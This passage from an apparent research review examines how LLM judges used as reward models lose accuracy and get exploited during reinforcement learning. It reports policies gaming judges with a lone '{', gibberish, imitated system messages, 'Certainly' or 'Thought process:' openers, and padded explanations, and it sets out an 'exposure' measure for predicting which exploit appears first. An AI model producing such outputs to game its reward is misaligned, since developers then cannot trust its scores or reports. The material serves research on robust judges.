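Retraining helped in all nine cases. The average gain was only 1.1 points with SFT, compared with 5.2 with DPO and 5.8 with both. The retrained judges did about as well as the old ones on older answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher.

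The judges' scores fell most, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that weren't in their training data. The new questions don't seem to be harder, because the base models hadn't trained on either set and their scores on the two differed by at most 1.7 points. The judges had apparently learned something specific to their training questions, perhaps the solutions. In reinforcement learning, a developer usually knows the questions in advance and could train the judge on them. But a benchmark that included the judge's training questions would overstate how well it works on new ones.

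The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge. There, the judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on answers from stronger generators and 1.1 to 4.5 points on new questions. These results cover only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B.

### What a six-point loss does to a close ranking

Mistral-24B trained with both methods had the largest drop in future-proofing, from 71.4% to 65.2%. Suppose a team uses this judge to choose between two late checkpoints, A and B, of one policy. A solves 55% of the problems that only one of them solves. The judge compares their answers to 200 such problems, and the team keeps the checkpoint with more wins.

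Even a perfect judge would rank B first about 8% of the time, because of chance in which problems come up. If the imperfect judge's verdict on the pairs it fails depends only on the order of the answers, those verdicts amount to coin tosses, and the risk of choosing B is about 16% at the old accuracy and 18% at the new one. If the judge instead picks the wrong answer in both orders every time, the risk rises from about 27% to 33%. Restoring the original reliability would take about 20% more problems in the coin-toss case and twice as many in the other.

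If the difference were clearer, with A the solver 70% of the time, the risk of choosing B would stay below 5% even on the more pessimistic assumption. The loss therefore matters most late in a project, when the remaining candidates are close. The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors favour neither checkpoint. If B had learned to produce something that the judge overrates, testing on more problems would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

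### How much continual training recovers

Retraining from scratch took about 2,800 steps. Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which they trained the old judge for about 1,000 more steps on answers from the stronger generators. They did this only with DPO.

On new questions, continual training raised the old Llama judge's accuracy on these answers from 33.9% to 37.2%, about half the gain from full retraining. Mistral-24B recovered about a sixth of the gain and Ministral-8B none. Singh and colleagues write that full retraining has almost no remaining advantage for these two judges, but the accuracies they report show it ahead by 3.7 and 4.3 points. The gap between each judge's accuracy on the weaker and stronger generators' answers did nearly vanish, mostly because the judges got worse on the weaker ones.

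On questions from the training set, all three judges recovered between a third and a half of the gain, but Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B improved little or not at all on new questions. With a setting that let the judges move further from their starting point, these two ended up 1.7 and 3.0 points below the old judges on new questions. A short update is evidently not a reliable substitute for full retraining.

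Maths judges are also unusually easy to retrain, because their judgments can be checked against known answers. For essays or advice, people or a stronger model would have to judge new outputs as the policy changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes DIAL, which starts with a reward model trained on older preference data and keeps adapting it to the current policy's answers during reinforcement learning. The policy learned faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate test.

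### Whether prompted judges lose accuracy too

No study appears to have tested a fine-tuned judge and a prompted frontier model on the same change of generators. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who tested their three base models with only a prompt. On new maths questions, these prompted models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points (3.5 on average) when the outputs came from the stronger generators instead of the weaker ones, and the nine fine-tuned judges lost 3.6 on average.

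This suggests that much of the loss comes from stronger generators making mistakes that are harder to spot, and that fine-tuning isn't the main cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the base models scored only 28% to 38% on the stronger generators' answers, not far above guessing, so they had less accuracy to lose. But a fine-tuned judge is still fairly clearly the better choice for a developer limited to small models, because every old fine-tuned judge was more accurate on these answers than its base model. Mistral-24B scored 65.2% when trained with both methods, compared with 38.0% for its base model.

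Larger prompted judges also have trouble with stronger generators. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The judge saw a problem and one solution, with no reference answer, and reasoned before accepting or rejecting the solution. The study measured how often judges rejected wrong answers using only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, to avoid confusing the effect of stronger generators with that of harder problems.

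On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o also rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the generators got stronger. Zhou and colleagues found that answers from weak generators often contain contradictions, which a judge can detect without solving the problem. An answer from a stronger generator may miss a case early on and then follow consistently from that mistake. The same decline in rejection rates appeared with other prompts, with reasoning models as judges and with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge.

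GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in filtering out wrong answers also shrank as the generators improved. All these judges date from 2024 and 2025. A current frontier model may detect many of the errors they missed, but current policies also make subtler errors.

The fall from 68% to 17% isn't comparable with the much smaller losses in the shelf-life study. The judges in that study always had a correct answer to compare with the wrong one, which probably made the error easier to find. A pointwise judge in reinforcement learning has no correct answer to compare with. Suppose its rejection rate for wrong answers falls from 68% to 17% while the policy improves from 40% to 80% correct. Out of 100 answers, it would wrongly reward about 19 at the start and 17 at the end, even though the number of wrong answers would have fallen by two-thirds.

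### Added noise and exploitable error

A judge can become less accurate without becoming easier to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, it doesn't depend on anything in the question or the answer. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce answers with that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

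With random errors, suppose the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of correct ones. Correct answers earn 1 − m on average and wrong answers earn f, so the advantage of being correct is

1 − m − f

If m is 0.5 and f is 0.2, correct answers get an average reward of 0.5 and wrong ones 0.2. This judge is very noisy, but the policy can't raise a wrong answer's chance of acceptance above 20% by changing how it's written, so it can increase its reward only by being right more often.

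*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared how random and systematic scoring errors affect reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. An exact checker scored the answers, and the researchers added errors to its verdicts. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy.

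Systematically rejecting correct answers also caused only a delay. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word. Its reasoning stayed mostly correct, but its accuracy levelled off lower than with an error-free checker. When the accepted word was "python", the policy wrote code-like text followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

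Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using a quantity called conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is

C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain t

where A* is the GRPO advantage each answer would get from an error-free checker. If two of four answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger that appears only in the correct answers has C = +1, and one that appears only in the wrong ones has C = −1. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative C tended to cause collapse, while those with a positive C tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative C faded during training and did no harm.

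A checker's initial error rate could be misleading. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value, and accuracy plateaued. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side, halving the range of accepted errors, the checker started with fewer false positives, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches a policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

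These experiments used small models, simple arithmetic and deliberately designed errors. But the results show why a developer can't predict from accuracy alone how a shift will affect training. If a judge's accuracy falls from 71% to 65%, the new errors may be scattered and mostly slow the policy's learning. But the judge may also now reliably prefer one kind of bad answer. To find out, the developer would have to check whether the wrong verdicts share a feature that the policy could produce more often.

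The errors that Zhou and colleagues describe do share a feature, since the judges are more likely to accept a wrong answer when its reasoning is coherent. Coherent reasoning usually accompanies correct answers, so the arithmetic experiments suggest that rewarding it would cause a plateau rather than a collapse. No one seems to have tested this with a language-model judge.

Retraining a judge also corrects for drift more reliably than it removes exploits. Any fresh sample of the policy's answers helps with drift, but retraining removes an exploit only if the sample contains it and the labeler recognizes it as wrong.

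As another remedy, Egashira and colleagues used the error-free checker for some training steps. Using it every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau. In a run that collapsed, this only delayed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required using the checker every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

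## Does accuracy on a fixed test predict resistance to optimization?

Testing a judge on a fixed set of labelled answers takes much less compute than training a policy against it. One training run in Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments took about three days on 32 GPUs. Developers would avoid many such runs if the judge with the best test score were also the hardest to exploit.

The same study comes closest to a controlled check of that hope. Fine-tuning made its 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge more accurate on the fixed test, but the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge after about 450 iterations and showed no sign of exploiting the original.

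### One model before and after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues built the fine-tuned judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer 1,000 maths questions eight times each, and GPT-4o decided which answers matched the reference. The smaller model then judged the answers, and the researchers kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, removed duplicates, and trained the model on the roughly 20,000 that remained. They hoped this would make its judgments shorter and more focused. All the answers it learned to judge were genuine attempts to solve a problem.

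The fixed test used only answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, because only those reach the judge in training. Fine-tuning raised the judge's average recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73.

The table shows the accuracy of the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, after training on three datasets. The first two columns give its average on six maths benchmarks, and the third gives its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

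| Judge behind the rule-based checker | DeepScaleR, maths (%) | Skywork-OR1, maths (%) | WebInstruct-Verified, science (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, prompted | 57.3 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-Verifier, fine-tuned | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Adding R1-Distill-Verifier to the rules barely helped on the first dataset and hurt performance on the other two. In science, exploitation began after about 200 steps, and the policy scored slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

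General-Verifier is also a fine-tuned judge with 1.5 billion parameters that reasons before giving a verdict. It improved the policy on all three datasets, with no evidence of exploitation. So fine-tuning a small generative judge doesn't always make it exploitable, and something more specific about R1-Distill-Verifier must explain why it was exploited.

The prompt is one possible explanation, because it changed along with the weights. The prompt for the original DeepSeek model contained the reference and the policy's answer but not the question, along with an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The prompt for R1-Distill-Verifier added the question and omitted that instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question sharply reduced a prompted Qwen model's false positives on maths, so adding it could have made the fine-tuned judge easier to fool. No one has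 reported testing the two judges with their prompts swapped.

### Thirteen kinds of worthless answer

Huang and colleagues also tested 16 judges directly. They devised 13 kinds of worthless answer and paired each kind with each of 471 maths problems. Some were lone symbols or strings of 1,000 random characters, like the answers the policy had found. Others claimed to be correct without showing working, imitated a system message, or repeated "yes" 20 times.

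The table compares accuracy on the fixed test with the average share of worthless answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Kind | Precision | Recall | Worthless answers accepted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | prompted | 0.66 | 0.54 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | prompted | 0.67 | 0.54 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | prompted | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | prompted | 0.84 | 0.51 | 3.7 |
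| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | prompted | 0.80 | 0.55 | 22.8 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B | fine-tuned, generative | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | fine-tuned, generative | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7 |
| xVerify-0.5B | fine-tuned, discriminative | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| xVerify-3B | fine-tuned, discriminative | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4 |

Judges with nearly the same test results can differ greatly in how often they accept worthless answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B and its maths version have almost identical precision and recall, but the maths version accepted nearly four times as many worthless answers. R1-Distill-Verifier and xVerify-0.5B both have a recall of 0.62, but R1-Distill-Verifier accepted 18.8% of worthless answers, compared with 0.1% for xVerify-0.5B.

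After fine-tuning, the DeepSeek model accepted imitation system messages 32.5% of the time, up from 1.7%, but its acceptance of gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. A developer who saw the gibberish rate nearly halve might have thought the problem was under control, yet gibberish was still one of the two main exploits that the policy found.

Large general models mostly did well. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers on average, and its rate exceeded 2% only for imitation system messages, where it was 10.0%. The maths version of the same size accepted 12.0%, including 37.8% of the answers that merely claimed to be correct and gave a hollow reason. The maths versions were also easier to fool at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They had extra training in mathematics but none as judges, so other kinds of specialization may carry a similar risk. Larger models in the ordinary Qwen2.5 series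 were harder to fool, but Huang and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't remove the weakness. They didn't test any frontier models in this way.

The 1.2% figure seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty answers two-thirds of the time. The prompts probably explain most of the difference, since only theirs included the question.

### Why xVerify resisted

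The xVerify judges were the hardest to fool, even though they are fine-tuned. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using different prompts, and people relabelled the harder maths problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. The team then varied the form of the answers, for instance by putting a letter in a box or replacing a number with an equivalent expression, which brought the training set to 43,204 examples. The resulting judges have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all were more than 95% accurate, even on benchmarks left out of their training.

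Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify behind the usual rule-based checker. The run lasted at least 550 steps, well past the point where R1-Distill-Verifier had failed. At the seven checkpoints they report, the training reward was never more than 0.004 above the reward based on GPT-4o, and the gap didn't grow. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 6.9% to 21.7%. This is a single run, but it shows that a fine-tuned judge can withstand the same kind of training under which another failed.

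The researchers give two reasons for the difference. First, a generative judge writes text before it reaches a verdict, and a strange input can introduce errors into that text. When the policy answered a sum with "{", R1-Distill-Verifier interpreted the symbol as a set containing 0.3, the correct answer, then argued that a set with one number is equivalent to that number and marked the answer correct. A discriminative judge can't fail this way because it writes no argument. Second, they suggest that training a model only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones teaches it to ignore irrelevant features, whereas a model that learns to write whole judgments can also pick up stylistic cues.

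The example makes the first reason plausible, but the two models also differ in their training data. xVerify trained on answers from many models, with some human labels, while R1-Distill-Verifier trained on one model's answers to 1,000 questions. Either the format or the data could account for the result. Training the same base model on the same answers, once with reasoning and once without, could separate the two effects.

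Other results also suggest that format isn't the whole explanation. The generative models Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 2.2% and 1.2% of the worthless answers. In Zhou and colleagues' bias tests, a discriminative judge trained on ordinary preference data was easier to sway than a generative one trained from the same model. Those judges compared open-ended answers without a reference. Giving a verdict without writing anything first may help mainly when the judge only has to match an answer to a key, which takes little reasoning.

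Training data can also matter, since Master-RM became resistant partly by training on empty openers labelled as incorrect. Chen and colleagues describe no such examples for xVerify, so its resistance must have come from training on ordinary answers, the verdict format, or both.

### Exposure

A judge's weakness affects training only if the policy produces the output that triggers it. Exposure, a measure that *Which Loopholes Get Found?* introduced, takes account of this. For each pattern of bad answer,

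exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers in a training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. The result is the number of times per step that the judge can be expected to reward the pattern at the start of training.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step and 2% of them are a lone "{". R1-Distill-Verifier accepts that symbol as a correct answer 63% of the time, so it would accept about 3.2 of them per step on average. The original DeepSeek model accepts it 13% of the time, or about 0.7 per step.

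The researchers wanted to know whether exposure, calculated before training, would predict which pattern a policy exploits first. They used 14 patterns: the 13 above and openers such as "Thought process:". Only 19 of the 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of them, too few for exploitation to be likely in a short run.

They therefore seeded the worthless strings into the policy before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers with about a quarter replaced by the strings. Each string made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the policy, so every string was rare in one version and common in another. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. The experiment shows which string a policy exploits when it already produces several, but not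 how often exploitation arises naturally.

The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, supplied the gold standard. A pattern counted as exploited if the share of outputs that were wrong, showed the pattern and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only 2.

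The researchers also measured how often each score ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where guessing would give 0.5. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, the result was 0.974 for exposure and 0.937 for the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate alone therefore predicts well which patterns get exploited, and exposure mainly improves the prediction of which one comes first.

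Static accuracy scored 0.379, so more accurate judges were, if anything, slightly more likely to be exploited. The table shows why, listing each judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers, half of them right and half wrong, and how many of its three runs on hard problems showed exploitation.

| Judge | Kind | Static accuracy (%) | Runs with exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | prompted | 93.3 | 1 of 3 |
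| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | prompted | 96.7 | 3 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B | fine-tuned, generative | 97.9 | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify-0.5B | fine-tuned, discriminative | 98.5 | 0 of 3 |

The least accurate judge resisted optimization better than the next two, and the most accurate resisted it best. Four judges are too few to show that higher accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit, but the results show that small differences in accuracy poorly predict which judge will resist optimization. The policy exploited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in every hard-problem run, so prompted judges can fail as completely as fine-tuned ones.

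### The DeepSeek pair again

The policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original DeepSeek model in one of three. Huang and colleagues found the same ordering with a different policy. Each run with one judge was matched with a run with the other that started from the same policy, so the policies' initial behavior can't explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues had guessed that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original model. Exposure suggests a simpler explanation, that the original model was less likely to accept the string the policy found, a lone "{". In their own probe, the two judges accepted symbols at similar rates, 23.6% and 29.5%, but those rates are averages over several symbols. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports rates of 13% and 63% for "{" alone. A developer who tests a judge on categories of bad answers can miss the one answer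 in a category that a policy exploits.

The new runs kept the same two prompts, though, so they don't show whether the fine-tuning or the prompt made R1-Distill-Verifier accept the bracket.

The number of answers sampled may explain why exploitation arose without seeding in the first study. Its runs sampled 8,192 answers per iteration, or about 3.7 million by iteration 450, while a 300-step run in the second study sampled 76,800 in total. If the first study's policies produced worthless answers as rarely as the small Qwen model did, about one would have appeared per iteration. The comparison is rough because the policies differed and larger batches dilute the effect of any one answer. Still, it suggests that a short, small trial run with no exploitation is weak evidence that a long one will be safe.

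Newer models can have the same weakness in a narrower form. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model used as a prompted judge, accepted "{" for 84.7% of the problems but almost never accepted the other strings, so it would look safe in an audit that left out the bracket. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" 1.5% of the time and hardly anything else.

### Patches, difficulty and takeovers

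The researchers also tested exposure by blocking one pattern by rule and repeating a run. They did this four times, recording a prediction before each run. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

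Blocking one exploit gained very little time when several others were available, which weakens the argument that developers can repair a fine-tuned judge one flaw at a time. However, the alternatives had been planted deliberately, and an ordinary policy might take longer to find its next exploit.

Six further runs tested whether the formula needs both the false-positive rate and the frequency. Each run seeded only two patterns, in a total of 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In two of the runs, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the patterns were "{" and "Thought process:". The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69% of the time, but the policy wrote "{" about four times as often and exploited it first in both runs. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, even when the other pattern had a higher false-positive rate or frequency.

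All the exploitation in the main runs took place on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None took place on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO's method of comparing answers within a group accounts for much of this. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

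An accepted answer's advantage is about 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the answers in its group, and about 0.7 if it accepts 65%. Training therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly on a hard problem, because the group contains few correct answers. The judges were no more likely to accept a worthless answer on hard problems than on easy ones, so testing a judge's false-positive rate wouldn't have revealed the difference.

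Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the policy adopts its first exploit. In six runs, the policy later began to exploit a second pattern, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. The reason is again that answers are compared within a group. Early on, a pattern has to score higher than the policy's ordinary answers, so the pattern that most often both appears and gets accepted grows first. Once it fills most of the group, another pattern can grow only if the judge accepts it even more often and the policy still produces it sometimes. In one of the runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "Thought process:" reached the threshold for exploitation 10 steps after "{" and had replaced it by the end of the run.

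Calculating exposure takes little sampling, since 4,000 answers from the starting policy were enough to find every pattern that could come first, but someone must already know which patterns to look for. These results cover 14 known patterns, one 1.5-billion-parameter policy and maths problems with whole-number answers. A stronger policy might find an exploit that isn't among the 14.

### Prompted judges without an answer key

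All the judges above compared an answer with a reference. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied prompted judges that were given only a problem and a proposed solution. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The judges were eight small open models that had not been fine-tuned for judging. They answered only yes or no, and the reward depended on how much more probable "yes" was than "no".

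Before training, Wang measured how well each judge separated right from wrong among the policy's own answers. His measure, the AUC, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. He then set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers and tracked the share of wrong answers above it. From this he calculated the fooled fraction

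h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training and FPR is the rate later on. If h is 0, training hasn't made the judge any easier to fool. If h is 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer.

The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33% real accuracy. The later false-positive rate and the fooled fraction are averages over steps 101 to 150.

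| Judge | AUC | False positives at start (%) | False positives later (%) | Fooled fraction | Policy's real accuracy at step 150 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16 | 47 | 0.37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27 | 86 | 0.82 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28 | 76 | 0.67 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27 | 89 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45 | 91 | 0.83 | 11 |
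| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43 | 99 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45 | 99 | 0.98 | 9 |

Here the fixed test predicts resistance. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also harder to fool.

The prediction is rough, however. Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had similar AUCs and began with almost the same false-positive rate, but their fooled fractions ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo-2. A developer could use the AUC to rule out the weakest judges, but would need a training run to choose among the rest.

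Wang detected no real improvement even with the best judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 percentage points when he rewarded it for correct answers, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their scores. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve under the correct reward either, so its fall in accuracy under weak judges is stronger evidence of the judges' effect than its lack of a gain under the strong one.

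The exploits were mostly fluent, confident solutions with wrong answers, unlike a lone bracket, and they were not unusually long. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted the answer. An AI agent classified 220 answers that the judges had accepted but the automatic grading had marked wrong, using the first mistake in each. The policy had set the problem up wrongly in 127, made an arithmetic slip in 54 and misread a quantity in 28. Five were correct answers that the grading had misread.

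Wang also tested the idea that a judge is safe as long as it is far more capable than the policy, which would favour frontier models as judges of small policies. In the comparison he had planned for this, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, but the small policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead. However, 12 combinations were too few to separate the effects of ability and lead statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

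*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern with larger prompted judges, which decided whether medical and scientific answers met each item in a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b agreed 92% of the time. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint. But the panel also rejected some of the newly earned credit throughout the gpt-oss-120b run, so the more accurate judge reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

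### When a fixed test does predict exploitation

These results seem to conflict with the DeepSeek comparison, in which only the more accurate judge failed. Wang reconciles the two by limiting his conclusion to prompted judges. That limit is sensible because fine-tuning can raise a judge's test score without improving its verdicts on anything else. But it doesn't explain why xVerify was both accurate and resistant, or why the policy exploited the prompted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B so easily.

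A better explanation is that a fixed test predicts exploitation when it contains the kind of answer the policy will exploit. Wang's policies exploited fluent wrong solutions, and his test consisted of the policies' own solutions, right and wrong. A judge that often accepted those mistakes at the start was also most vulnerable to exploitation during training. The DeepSeek comparison used a test of sincere answers, but the policy exploited brackets and gibberish, which such a test doesn't cover.

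Whether the judge has a reference answer helps determine which kind of exploit appears. Without one, the judge has to find the mistake in a solution, and plausible mistakes are common from the first training step. In Wang's run with Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller policy, about 77% of the early training answers were wrong. The judge had accepted 16% of wrong answers before training, so roughly one answer in eight was both wrong and acceptable to the judge, and training could reward ordinary mistakes without the policy finding an unusual exploit. With a reference, the judge can reject a fluent solution because its final number doesn't match, and the remaining gaps are more likely to involve answers with no number to compare. Because those answers are rare at first, their frequency matters a great deal.

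On this view, a developer can improve a fixed test by adding likely exploits to it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, for a task in which a 4-billion-parameter policy had to name the features of a request that led a set of access rules to allow or block it. The rules covered only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered in each case and calculate the true reward.

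The researchers then built several flawed scorers and, before training, tested them on explanations of known quality, some of which were padded with irrelevant features. They recorded how often each scorer ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score too high or too low. One scorer checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so padding did not lower an explanation's score. It ranked the worse explanation higher 20.8% of the time and tended to score too high.

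When trained with that scorer, the policy padded its explanations, in one case naming eight features where three decided the outcome. The scorer's reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. At the same rate of wrong preferences, scorers that overrated explanations did more damage than scorers that underrated them, although repeat experiments left the size of this difference uncertain. Flaws that left the ranking of explanations mostly intact did no harm.

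Most of these scorers were simple programs, and a language-model judge was among the harmless ones, so the results are weak evidence for choosing between fine-tuned and prompted judges. The method is easier to apply to such judges. The equivalent of the padded explanations would be brackets, openers and bare claims of correctness for a judge with a reference answer, and the policy's own most convincing mistakes for a judge without one.

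## Does a judge that reasons before scoring resist exploitation better?

In the mathematics experiments, R1-Distill-Verifier reasoned before scoring and still accepted a lone bracket as correct, while xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, resisted exploitation. This suggests that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, but the two judges had different training data, and both compared answers with a key. Reasoning might still help a judge catch convincing mistakes that a quick verdict misses. A fairer test keeps the model and the data the same and changes only whether the judge reasons.

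### Reasoning on fixed tests

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* using Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or reason first. They prompted models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to pick the better answer in pairs from RewardBench, using the same prompt in both modes and showing each pair in both orders.

Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7%. Most of the gain came from the two parts of the benchmark where the model had scored lowest. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8% on Chat Hard, where the differences between answers are subtle, and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning problems. On Chat Hard, reasoning corrected 22.5% of the verdicts and turned 4.0% from right to wrong. Reasoning used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as a direct verdict. Putting seven worked examples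 in the prompt used about eight times as much and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points.

The researchers also gave the 4-billion-parameter model misleading cues and measured how often its verdict stayed the same.

| Cue | Verdicts unchanged, direct (%) | Verdicts unchanged, with reasoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two answers swap places | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
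| A supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| A demographic label for the author | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| An irrelevant sentence about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| A longer version of the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Reasoning improved resistance to every cue, although padding the worse answer still changed about one verdict in six. On the benchmark itself, the smallest model's average accuracy rose by about 10 points with reasoning but stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and on safety questions. On safety questions, a written rubric helped the 4-billion-parameter model more than reasoning did (95.3% against 87.7%).

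These are fixed tests of superficial features, with nothing searching for the judge's errors.

### Judges that copy a larger model

Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of judge in reinforcement learning on open-ended requests, where no answer key exists. They followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. Its written reasoning is open for others to copy. The experiment had four steps:

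1. gpt-oss-120b scored answers from a public preference dataset on a scale from 0 to 9, reasoning at length each time. After filtering, this gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to output only the score. These are the discriminative judges.
3. They fine-tuned the three smaller models to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its score, a method called distillation, and then trained them further with GRPO. These are the reasoning judges.
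4. They trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

In the GRPO stage of step 3, a reasoning judge earned the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold standard's score and ŝ is the judge's. A score that is off by one earns 0.99, a score that is off by three earns 0.89, and an unreadable output earns −1. The main benefit of this stage was that unreadable outputs fell from between 5% and 10% to under 1%.

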